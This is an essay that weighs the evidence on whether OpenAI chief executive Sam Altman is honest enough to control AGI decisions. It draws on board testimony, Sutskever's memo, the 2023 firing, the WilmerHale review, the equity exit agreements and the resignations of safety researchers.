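# Should Sam Altman be trusted to control decisions about AGI?

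## OpenAI's original structure and Altman's career before 2023

Sam Altman is an American entrepreneur and investor who co-founded OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, in 2015. He has been its chief executive since 2019, apart from five days in November 2023 after its directors dismissed him. OpenAI says it aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and to make sure everyone benefits from it. Several former directors, executives and researchers say Altman is not honest enough to lead that effort. OpenAI's investors, its later board and most of its 2023 staff backed him.

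Much of the dispute is about the powers of OpenAI's chief executive, who has a large say in when to start training a more capable model, how long to test it, and whether to release it, hold it back or pause the work. He also negotiates who gets the technology and on what terms, and he shapes what everybody else hears about these decisions. Outside directors have other jobs and learn most of what they know about the company from its managers. Governments are even further removed. In May 2023 Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee on the oversight of AI, and a month later he argued in public that anyone training models above a certain capability should have to pass a certification process, with external audits and safety tests. Such rules would make overseers less dependent on a chief executive's word, but none applied to OpenAI at the time.

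A board can correct a chief executive's bad judgement, but false information from him can leave it unaware that anything needs correcting. Directors who think a planned release is reckless can argue and vote against it, but they may see no reason to object if they wrongly believe that a safety review took place. The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* (2025), a review of two books about the company, also argued that honesty matters because of the stakes. It concluded that a boss who does not seem fully trustworthy is a problem anywhere, and a worse one at a firm building technology this powerful.

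### A charity in control of a business

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. By 2019 it had collected about $130 million of that money, and Altman was warning that it might need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised. That year it set up a for-profit arm that could take money from investors but capped their returns. The nonprofit's board controlled this business and could remove the chief executive by majority vote.

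These directors did not answer to shareholders. Fortune (2023) quoted the duty that OpenAI's charter set out instead: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own, and company directors ordinarily owe it to the company and its owners. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no vote when the board dismissed Altman, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard the news about a minute before the public did. The board was also responsible for deciding when OpenAI had reached AGI, which had financial consequences because Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI systems.

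The founders meant this arrangement to let directors turn down profit for the sake of safety. Its weakness was that humanity, which the directors were supposed to serve, had no practical way to hold them to account. Shareholders with money at risk tend to ask questions, hire analysts and replace boards that fail them. The nonprofit board had no comparable group behind it, and the people who supplied OpenAI's money, computers and labour all had interests of their own. On paper, the directors had nearly complete power over the chief executive, but how much of it they could use depended on what they knew and who would support them.

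### "The board can fire me"

Altman himself cited the board's power as a reason for reassurance. At the Bloomberg Technology Summit in San Francisco on June 22, 2023, the journalist Emily Chang told him he had an incredible amount of power and asked, according to Analytics India Magazine, "Why should we trust you?" "You shouldn't," he replied, according to *Sam Altman*, Fast Company's list of quotations from the event. "No one person should be trusted here." He noted that he held no super-voting shares, which many technology founders use to outvote all the other owners, and added, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." He also said that the technology and its governance belonged to humanity as a whole, and that the board itself should become more democratic over time.

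This is a better argument than a plea of good character, because the public would be relying on an arrangement that would work even if Altman turned out to be untrustworthy. But the arrangement works only if the directors hear the truth about the company and a vote to dismiss him holds. The directors voted to dismiss him in November 2023, and he was back within days. Altman looked back on his earlier remark in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos two months later, saying, "The board did that" (Fortune, 2024).

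Altman also told Chang's audience that he owned no stake in OpenAI beyond an "immaterial" interest through an earlier investment by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run (Robison, 2023, *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*). Robison wrote that he had gone without equity at first so that a majority of the board would stay independent of the company. He said he had enough money and that the work gave him impact, interesting conversations and an interesting life. In March 2023, his old mentor Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, had given the New York Times two explanations for why Altman would do a job that did not make him richer. He said that people with enough money often do, and that Altman "likes power." Owning no shares removes a financial reason for rushing a dangerous product to market, but it does little to address a wish to be the person who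 decides.

Earlier that month, Altman had said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public any time soon because he might have to make "a very strange decision" that investors would dislike (Shin, 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now*). This reasoning fits OpenAI's mission, since stock-market investors might well punish a company that paused its best product on safety grounds. Staying private also meant there was one fewer group that could restrain him, so more of that responsibility fell to a handful of directors.

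### Loopt

Altman had already spent years answering to boards and partners. In 2005, at nineteen, he co-founded Loopt, a mobile app that showed people where their friends were on a map, and he left Stanford to run it. Loopt raised more than $30 million but never attracted a large number of users. The financial company Green Dot bought it in 2012 for about $43 million.

In December 2023 the Wall Street Journal published *Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets*, an investigation by Deepa Seetharaman and colleagues based on interviews with dozens of people, most of them unnamed. According to people familiar with the matter, a group of senior Loopt employees twice urged the board to fire Altman over behaviour they described as deceptive and chaotic. They complained about his side projects, at one point including a gay dating app he moved engineers onto, and about his truthfulness, sometimes on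 matters so small that one person called them paper cuts. At one stage they threatened to leave unless the board removed him, but the board kept him, with support from the venture-capital firm Sequoia. People familiar with Altman's thinking told the newspaper that he recalls no employee complaints beyond the normal yearly review of a chief executive.

The article quotes none of the directors on the charges, so the reasons for their decision are unclear. They may have looked into the complaints and found them petty, or they may equally have thought that a struggling start-up would be worth less without its founder. Sequoia, which had a partner on the board, had reasons to value Altman whether or not his staff were right. While at Loopt, he also worked as a scout for the firm and helped it make its first investment in Stripe, which became one of the most valuable start-ups in the country.

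One Loopt executive, chief operating officer Mark Jacobstein, did speak under his own name. He told the Journal that if Altman imagines a thing to be true, "it sort of becomes true in his head." Jacobstein called this an extraordinary trait for an entrepreneur with very ambitious plans, but added that it "may or may not lead one to stretch" and can make people uncomfortable. He was speaking from first-hand experience and was not accusing Altman of lying in the usual sense, since someone who has talked himself into a belief is not trying to deceive anybody. But a false report from Altman would still mislead a board that relied on it, even if he believed it.

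Keach Hagey's biography *The Optimist* (2025) covers the same events, but its reviewers describe the cause differently. According to The Economist's summary, colleagues twice tried to have Altman sacked because he pursued his own ideas without informing them. Publishers Weekly's review links a narrow escape at Loopt to allegations that in 2009 he helped former colleagues illegally reverse-engineer a competitor's code. This claim deserves little weight because it is a reviewer's one-line summary of the book's account of an allegation. Hagey is a Wall Street Journal reporter, so her book and the newspaper's article may share sources and should not count as independent confirmation of each other. In both accounts, senior people at Loopt tried to remove Altman and the board refused.

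### The departure from Y Combinator

Y Combinator, an early investor in Loopt, gives young companies a little money and a lot of advice in return for a share of the business. In 2014 Graham chose Altman, then 28, to succeed him as its president. The choice surprised people in Silicon Valley because Altman had never run a successful start-up. He expanded the firm greatly. He also created a nonprofit, YC Research, which housed his own projects, including OpenAI, and which he ran without the firm's longtime partners. By early 2018 he was barely present at headquarters, and he left in March 2019.

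The claim that Y Combinator pushed Altman out first appeared in print in November 2023, in a Washington Post report that Gulf News also ran as *Sam Altman's polarizing past hints at OpenAI board's reason for firing him*. Three people familiar with the incident said that Graham flew from the United Kingdom to San Francisco to dismiss his protégé because he worried that Altman was putting his own interests ahead of the organisation's. Two of them and a fourth person said that Altman was often absent as president and put personal priorities ahead of his official duties. One person said the largest of those priorities was OpenAI. All of these sources were anonymous, and readers cannot tell which of them, if any, witnessed the conversation between Graham and Altman. The following month the Journal reported that partners had lost faith in Altman and that the firm's leaders had asked him to resign.

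Graham disputes the word "fired". He told the Journal that if anyone had fired Altman, it was Jessica Livingston, Graham's wife and co-founder, and that the word would be wrong in any case "because he agreed immediately." Livingston confirmed this. In May 2024 Graham wrote on X that they had not wanted Altman to leave, only to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI. He said that when OpenAI was going to have a for-profit arm with Altman as its chief executive, Livingston told Altman that Y Combinator would need another president if he meant to work on OpenAI full-time. Graham added that they would have been just as happy if Altman had chosen Y Combinator.

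Graham and Livingston are the best witnesses to what happened between them and Altman, because they took part in it. But they are not disinterested, because Y Combinator owns part of OpenAI. The technology writer John Gruber (2026), citing a single unnamed source, put the stake at about 0.6 percent and estimated that it was worth more than $5 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. Gruber adds, fairly, that the stake does not invalidate Graham's opinion of Altman.

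Their account doesn't explain why the partnership refused Altman a part-time role. He had proposed to stop being president and become chairman, and according to the Journal, he announced the change in a post on the firm's website before the partnership had agreed to it. The partnership never agreed, and the announcement later disappeared from the post. If the only problem had been that nobody can do two full-time jobs, the firm would have had little reason to refuse him an honorary chair. The refusal makes it more likely that some partners wanted him gone.

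The sources who say Altman was expelled also do not say what would have happened if he had offered to give up OpenAI, which is the case in which the two accounts would really differ. They also combine several kinds of complaint. One concerns his absence, and another concerns money. Altman kept his own venture fund, Hydrazine, while barring other partners from running theirs, and used it to invest in start-ups he had found through Y Combinator. The Post reports that others at the firm also invested this way and that the practice played no part in his removal. According to The Economist, Hagey adds that he used Y Combinator equity to attract recruits to OpenAI, which some partners saw as a potential conflict of interest, and that the board meant to oversee him did not function. Most of these complaints concern loyalty and self-interest. The blog post is the episode that bears on candour, because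 in it Altman told the public that he held a position nobody had given him.

### Hagey's assessment, and the first years at OpenAI

Hagey had access to Altman, his family and his friends, and she judges him leniently overall. According to Keen On America, a podcast that interviewed her, she sees his greatest skill as persuading investors and talented researchers to believe in a vision of the future, and thinks OpenAI would not have succeeded without it. In this account, he also had great ambition and a gift for storytelling that raised large sums for fusion power, longer lives and superintelligence. She attributes some of his conduct to a dislike of conflict and to the haste that Silicon Valley admires. Publishers Weekly credits her with recognising his brilliance in business without hiding his contradictions, and notes that he mostly equivocated when she asked whether OpenAI, by becoming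 more commercial, had started the arms race it was founded to prevent. The Economist read her book alongside Karen Hao's more hostile *Empire of AI* (2025) and judged him more harshly than Hagey does. It said both books show a man whose habit of telling people what they want to hear helped build OpenAI and also nearly wrecked it.

His defenders see the same qualities and admire them. Keith Rabois, an investor whose wedding Altman officiated, told the Post that Altman had an uncanny eye for talent and a gift for negotiation, and that people find him polarising because "he is young, successful and ambitious, and people are envious." Envy might explain some of the anonymous complaints, but it does not explain Jacobstein's remark very well, since he meant it at least partly as praise.

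Some people at OpenAI distrusted Altman well before ChatGPT. Researchers concerned with safety fell out with him and left to found a rival, Anthropic, in 2021. Geoffrey Irving, a machine-learning researcher who worked for Altman for two years, wrote on X in November 2023 that Altman had always been nice to him but "lied to me on various occasions", and had been deceptive and manipulative towards others, including Irving's close friends. Irving's claim that Altman lied to him is firsthand, but he gave no examples and by then worked for a competitor, Google DeepMind. It is unclear from his post how much of Altman's treatment of others he saw himself and how much he heard from those friends.

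The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board used to talk regularly with its executives without informing Altman. During the pandemic, he told the director Tasha McCauley that he needed to know if the board spoke to employees, according to people familiar with the matter who talked to the Journal. Some directors took this as an attempt to limit their power, though a chief executive can have ordinary reasons for wanting it, such as avoiding conflicting instructions. Senior staff at Loopt had been able to complain about Altman directly to the people who could dismiss him, but an OpenAI employee who wanted to do the same would now have to expect Altman to hear about the conversation.

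## The November 2023 firing and the evidence later given under oath

In autumn 2023, Ilya Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo criticizing Altman's conduct, without telling him. Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a member of its nonprofit board. He sent the memo to the three independent directors: Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another.

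Two years later, Sutskever explained the secrecy in a deposition (sworn pretrial testimony) in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Musk's lawyer asked why Altman had not received the memo, and Sutskever said he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." Sutskever sent the memo by a form of disappearing email. He had also waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which became true after three directors left in 2023.

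### Five days in November

On Friday, November 17, the four directors fired Altman on a video call. In their public statement, they said he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. They made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his board seat and resigned the same day. In an internal memo, OpenAI told staff that the firing was not a response to "malfeasance" but gave them very little information about what Altman had done.

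Murati soon began working to bring Altman back. At one point he texted her to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is very bad" (reported from the trial by Fortune, 2026). On Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, former head of the video site Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. By one count, 745 of the 770 staff signed a letter on Monday threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and publicly apologised for his part in the firing.

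Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new members joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, who became chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman did not get his board seat back at first, and he agreed to an inquiry into his conduct.

### What the directors said he kept from them

Toner gave her first detailed public explanation in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said Altman had for years made the board's work harder by withholding information, misrepresenting events and in some cases lying outright. She also said two executives had told the directors about what they called psychological abuse, and had given them screenshots and documents. She and McCauley repeated much of this account under oath in video depositions that Musk's lawyers played to the jury in May 2026.

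One of Toner's examples was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), which covered the trial live, reports her testimony that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, and she concluded that Altman was not motivated to help it do its job. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board at the launch but left before the firing, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about it. Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him, so she has reasons to help his case, but her account matches Toner's. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview and did not foresee its success, which may explain why nobody thought to tell the directors. This failure to inform them does not show that anyone lied.

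Toner's complaint about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, comes closer to deception. She said Altman had not told the board that he owned the fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. The company replied that putting the fund in his name had been a quick, temporary arrangement and that he had no financial interest in it. He gave up control in 2024. If the company is right, he made no money from the fund, but the directors still needed to know that he owned it to judge his independence. By contrast, Zilis testified that Altman and Brockman did tell the board about their stakes in Helion, a fusion company from which OpenAI was considering buying power, and that they did not vote on the deal, according to the Californian news site Local News Matters (2026).

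Toner also said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. In her deposition she said he had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of the company's products. Of her accusations, this one matters most for AGI, because directors cannot check whether a product was properly tested as easily as they can find out that it is on sale.

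Altman and Toner also quarreled over a paper she co-wrote in October 2023, which mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safeguards. Altman told her it worried him because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was investigating the company. She said in 2024 that he then lied to other directors to push her off the board. Sutskever remembered the paper as praising OpenAI's rival Anthropic and called it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. He had discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it. So Altman had an arguable reason for wanting Toner gone, but her accusation is about how he tried to remove her.

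McCauley described the same loss of confidence. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she testified that the directors' concerns included resistance to oversight, lies and complaints from senior managers, and she told the court, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Both women said the board fired Altman over a pattern of behavior rather than a single act. Many boards would consider a pattern enough reason to dismiss a chief executive, but it is harder for outsiders to assess than a single act because it depends on many small incidents, most of which the public knows only in outline.

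### The Deployment Safety Board

More is known about one incident, which concerns the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), an internal body that OpenAI had set up with Microsoft to review new models for safety before release. Sutskever headed one section of his memo "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Mira was Murati, and Jason was Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which Altman presented at a developer conference less than two weeks before he was fired.

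Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, questioned Sutskever about this section in his deposition, and little of it was based on anything he had seen himself. All the screenshots had come from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had been for or against a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said of Altman's position. He had thought at the time that he knew, but only secondhand. He said he had since learned no facts that changed his view, but had learned how much firsthand knowledge matters.

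Murati did have firsthand knowledge. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said, "No." She had later checked with Kwon, whose account did not match Altman's, so she had the model reviewed as a precaution.

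Sutskever had passed on a report, but her testimony is an account from someone who spoke to both Altman and Kwon. It does not prove that Altman lied, because he may have believed that the lawyers had given the clearance. Kwon might have said something vague that Altman took for a yes, or Altman might have asked a different lawyer. Kwon could do the most to settle this by saying exactly what he told Altman and when. The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman told the court he disagreed with the witnesses who called him deceptive.

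It is also unclear whether any model skipped its review. Toner testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and that Altman told the directors the model did not need one. If Murati was talking about the same model, as the memo suggests, her account conflicts with Toner's unless the review came after the release. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that McCauley testified that Altman wrongly claimed legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo before a launch in India. But TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Microsoft deployed the earlier GPT-4 in India before the safety board had reviewed it. Someone may have merged two incidents. David Schizer, a nonprofit-law expert hired by Musk, told the jury that no board should accept such conduct from a chief executive, but he was asked to assume that the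 charge was true and had not investigated it.

This accusation has less support than you would expect from the number of people making it. Four people have now made some version of it, but Sutskever got his from Murati, and the three independent directors got his memo. Toner also says that Altman misled the board directly about the review, which would be separate evidence, but her claim that the review never happened conflicts with Murati's account.

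I think the most likely reading is that Altman told Murati something untrue about a safety procedure, and that she caught it before it did any harm.

 

Murati played down safety as a reason for her criticism of Altman. She called the criticism "completely management related" and said she had wanted him to lead clearly and not undermine her. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified about skipped reviews. She told the jury that the model deployed in India posed no huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful." Murati could check Altman's claim because she worked with Kwon every day. An outside director would have had to ask an employee, and Altman had already told McCauley that he needed to know about such conversations.

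### Sutskever's other answers

Much of the Sutskever memo also relies on secondhand evidence. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, but he heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap or anyone at Y Combinator. He named several colleagues the directors might want to question, but did not know whether the directors ever spoke to them. When asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo himself, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He did describe one episode from his own experience, saying that Altman had told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

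Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported from the trial that he spent about that long collecting evidence. According to the deposition, however, he thought about removal for a year without a plan, because it did not seem feasible, and gathered the screenshots after a director, most likely D'Angelo, asked for them. After a year of worry, he is unlikely to have acted on a whim, but he also had plenty of time to check with Kwon.

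Sutskever called the process that led to the firing "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Other witnesses at the trial said the directors had followed bad legal advice, but experts interviewed for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause. Sutskever had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way. But executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and by Sutskever's account Toner replied that this would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but "at that point in time, the answer was definitely 'No' for me." He supported Altman's return to save the company, but did not take back what he had written about Altman's honesty.

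That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a competitor. Sutskever testified that under the proposal Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, though he did not know which side had made the first approach. He said he joined a call on which Anthropic's leaders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. He was very unhappy about the idea and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter on the board. Toner has publicly disputed his account.

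OpenAI's lawyer used the episode to suggest that Toner had loyalties elsewhere, asking about her past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. These ties would be a fair reason to keep Toner out of any merger decision. But they do little to explain the firing, because the merger talks Sutskever described came after it, and Sutskever, who had pressed for Altman's removal, opposed the merger.

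Sutskever's interests conflict. He runs a competing laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, but he told the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He would lose a great deal of money if his testimony damaged the company. He also did not idealize the alternatives to Altman. He said that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at handling power, and that choosing that person will be "a lot like choosing between different politicians."

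### Why staff and investors wanted him back

The staff letter is the strongest evidence of support for Altman inside OpenAI, since nearly everyone who worked for him signed it. But people signed for different reasons. Campbell told the jury she signed because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Toner said in 2024 that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Others no doubt admired him, and had good reason to think the directors had behaved badly, because the board had removed a successful leader without explaining why.

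Murati testified that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", but she still wanted him to remain chief executive because the company "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also thought the board had not followed a process that anyone could trust. She said that after Altman came back, he still put off controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear. Toner criticised Murati, testifying that she had been waiting to see which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026).

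Employees had money at stake as well. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of shares from staff at a valuation of some $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale at risk. Thrive, Microsoft, Sequoia and Tiger Global all pushed for his return. They were protecting an investment, but their reasons were not only selfish, because a company that lost its staff could not carry out its mission either. Few of them can have known what Altman had told the directors about safety reviews. Microsoft had the most leverage, since it could hire the entire workforce. Zilis recalled Nadella saying at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she found terrifying.

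Staff and investors were judging whether OpenAI could survive without Altman. They were probably right that without him it could not have survived that week in anything like its existing form, but all of this is little evidence about whether the directors' charges were true.

### The WilmerHale review

The new board appointed Taylor and Summers as a special committee to examine the charges, and they hired the law firm WilmerHale. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers held dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives, and read more than 30,000 documents. They interviewed Sutskever. He testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but had been too far removed from the inquiry to judge its integrity.

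OpenAI reported that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. The lawyers found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. The board declared its confidence in Altman and Brockman, returned Altman to his seat and added three new directors.

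The finding clears Altman of some serious suspicions, notably financial misconduct and misleading investors, but it is much weaker evidence against the charge of dishonesty. Conduct can justify firing a chief executive without obliging the board to do it, and the lawyers accepted that the directors were entitled to fire Altman. OpenAI did not say whether the old board had been right to stop trusting him. The statement that product safety was not the cause is also compatible with Toner's account, because directors can stop trusting what a chief executive tells them about safety reviews without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

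Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable. Taylor and Summers defended the outcome in The Economist that May, writing that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of nearly daily contact. Their account deserves some weight because they dealt with him directly and had seen the lawyers' evidence. But they had taken over a company whose staff had just threatened to quit unless he returned, and a chief executive under investigation has good reason to be forthcoming with the people who will decide his future.

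OpenAI published only its own summary, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the evidence. Zilis testified that this worried her more than anything else about the affair, because she thought the firm had not told the public what really happened. The summary does not discuss any of the individual incidents in the Sutskever memo, including what Kwon told Altman about the Deployment Safety Board.

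## Exit agreements, safety resignations and the restructuring, 2024 to 2025

Two months after OpenAI's new board gave Altman his seat back, another dispute about his honesty began, this time with documentary evidence. On May 17, 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an exit agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company, or to reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned.

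### How the exit agreements worked

OpenAI staff often received most of their pay as equity. Because the company was private, they could sell it only when OpenAI organised a sale. Under the termination papers that Vox obtained, departing employees had 60 days to sign a release of legal claims or lose their vested equity, which could be worth millions of dollars. In two cases they had only seven days. When one departing employee asked for more time to find a lawyer, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing could affect the equity. One former employee, quoted by Fortune, said that keeping the equity was the only reason for signing.

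Altman apologised on X the day after the first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said of the clause that threatened to do so, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

Four days later Vox published leaked company documents, some of them signed by Altman. *Gizmodo's How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* treated them as a sign that he did know. The most important were the April 10, 2023 incorporation papers of the holding company that managed staff equity, and all three signatures on their signature page were Altman's. The papers allowed OpenAI to cancel the units of anyone who did not sign a release within 60 days, to reduce a dismissed employee's holding to zero, and to decide who could take part in a sale.

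Altman's signature proves that he approved the papers and had every opportunity to read them, but not that he read them. Chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers drafted, and a clause about departing staff is easy to miss in papers that set up a holding company. Vox reported no message or meeting in which anyone explained the clause to him.

The timing is more awkward for Altman. Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier. Altman also wrote in his post that the team had spent roughly the past month fixing the paperwork, but he did not say when he found out. If he learned of it when the team did, he had known for weeks before Vox wrote about it, and his apology left that out. If he learned of it from Vox, his executives had kept a serious problem from him. The evidence does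 not show which happened, and carelessness explains the signature at least as well as lying does.

Altman's assurance that OpenAI had never taken back equity also did not address whether former employees could sell it. When one departing employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign the exit agreement, the company stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him he could not take part in future sales, which would have left him no way to turn his equity into money. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell and that it did not expect this to change.

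OpenAI then dropped most of the policy. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company wrote to former employees on May 23 that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It removed the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork and released former employees from it unless the ban was "mutual", meaning OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Kwon apologised for the distress.

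Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman of lying about the exit agreements. At a staff meeting, Altman had also denied knowing of the clause, Futurism reported. In a declaration to a federal court in April 2025, Markov called him "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees", as Goldman reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (2025). Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, so his motives look better than those of many witnesses. But his conclusion appears to rest on the same leaked signatures, so it adds little to what Vox had shown. OpenAI did not respond directly to what he said about Altman.

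### Scarlett Johansson and the "Sky" voice

On May 13, 2024, the day OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation, Altman posted the single word "her" on X, the title of a 2013 film in which Scarlett Johansson voices an AI assistant. A week later Johansson said that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice the system, that she had declined, and that he had tried again two days before the demonstration. *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel* (Gerut, 2024) reports that her lawyer contacted Altman before OpenAI withdrew the voice, called Sky. OpenAI replied that Sky was the voice of another professional actress (Grantham-Philips, 2024), and Altman said the company had cast that actress before approaching Johansson. The Washington Post later reviewed documents and recordings that supported this order of events. They are good evidence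 against the suspicion that OpenAI looked for an imitator after Johansson refused. Altman's further claim, that OpenAI never intended Sky to resemble her, is harder to reconcile with his two requests and his post. Still, he may have made the comparison only after hearing the finished product, so the episode is weak evidence that he lied.

### The safety researchers who left

Jan Leike resigned the same week the first Vox article appeared. He had led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, who also left that month. The team studied how people could keep control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic.

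Leike's complaint was mostly about priorities, and a company can put products ahead of safety research without deceiving anybody. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The computing power promised to Leike's team raises more of a question about trust. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Leike said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and unnamed people familiar with its work told Fortune that it never received anything close to its share. OpenAI had not strictly broken the promise by May 2024, because the four years were not over, but disbanding the team after ten months meant it could never receive the rest.

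Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced her departure a few days later. She shared Leike's concerns and added that OpenAI needed to improve its decision-making, accountability, transparency, documentation and enforcement of its own policies. She did not accuse Altman of lying, but poor documentation of a company's decisions makes it harder for people to check what its chief executive told them.

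Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, had left in April. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement, even though he expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth. His refusal makes it hard to argue that he criticized OpenAI for personal gain, but it does not show that he was right about how OpenAI would behave.

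In June 2024 he and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, which Burga covered in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (2024). They argued that AI companies had financial reasons to avoid oversight and knew things about their systems that outsiders did not. They asked the companies to stop forbidding criticism, to set up a way to raise concerns anonymously with directors and regulators, and not to punish staff who went public when other routes failed. They addressed these requests to the whole industry and did not accuse Altman personally.

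Kokotajlo was blunter in the New York Times, saying that OpenAI's leaders were "recklessly racing to be the first" to build AGI. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the group offered few specifics. Confidentiality duties, which OpenAI had not lifted, may explain some of that, but readers still had only a general warning and few incidents to check. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was important, and already had an anonymous hotline for staff.

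Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, told a jury in 2026 that the company had become less focused on research and more on products, according to The Mendocino Voice. Her team studied the risks of AGI, including the danger that a few companies would control too much of the technology. She also worried that the directors who arrived after Altman's firing lacked their predecessors' experience of safety. At the end of 2024 she learned that OpenAI would dissolve her team. The company offered the team's members a chance to find other jobs there, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and left.

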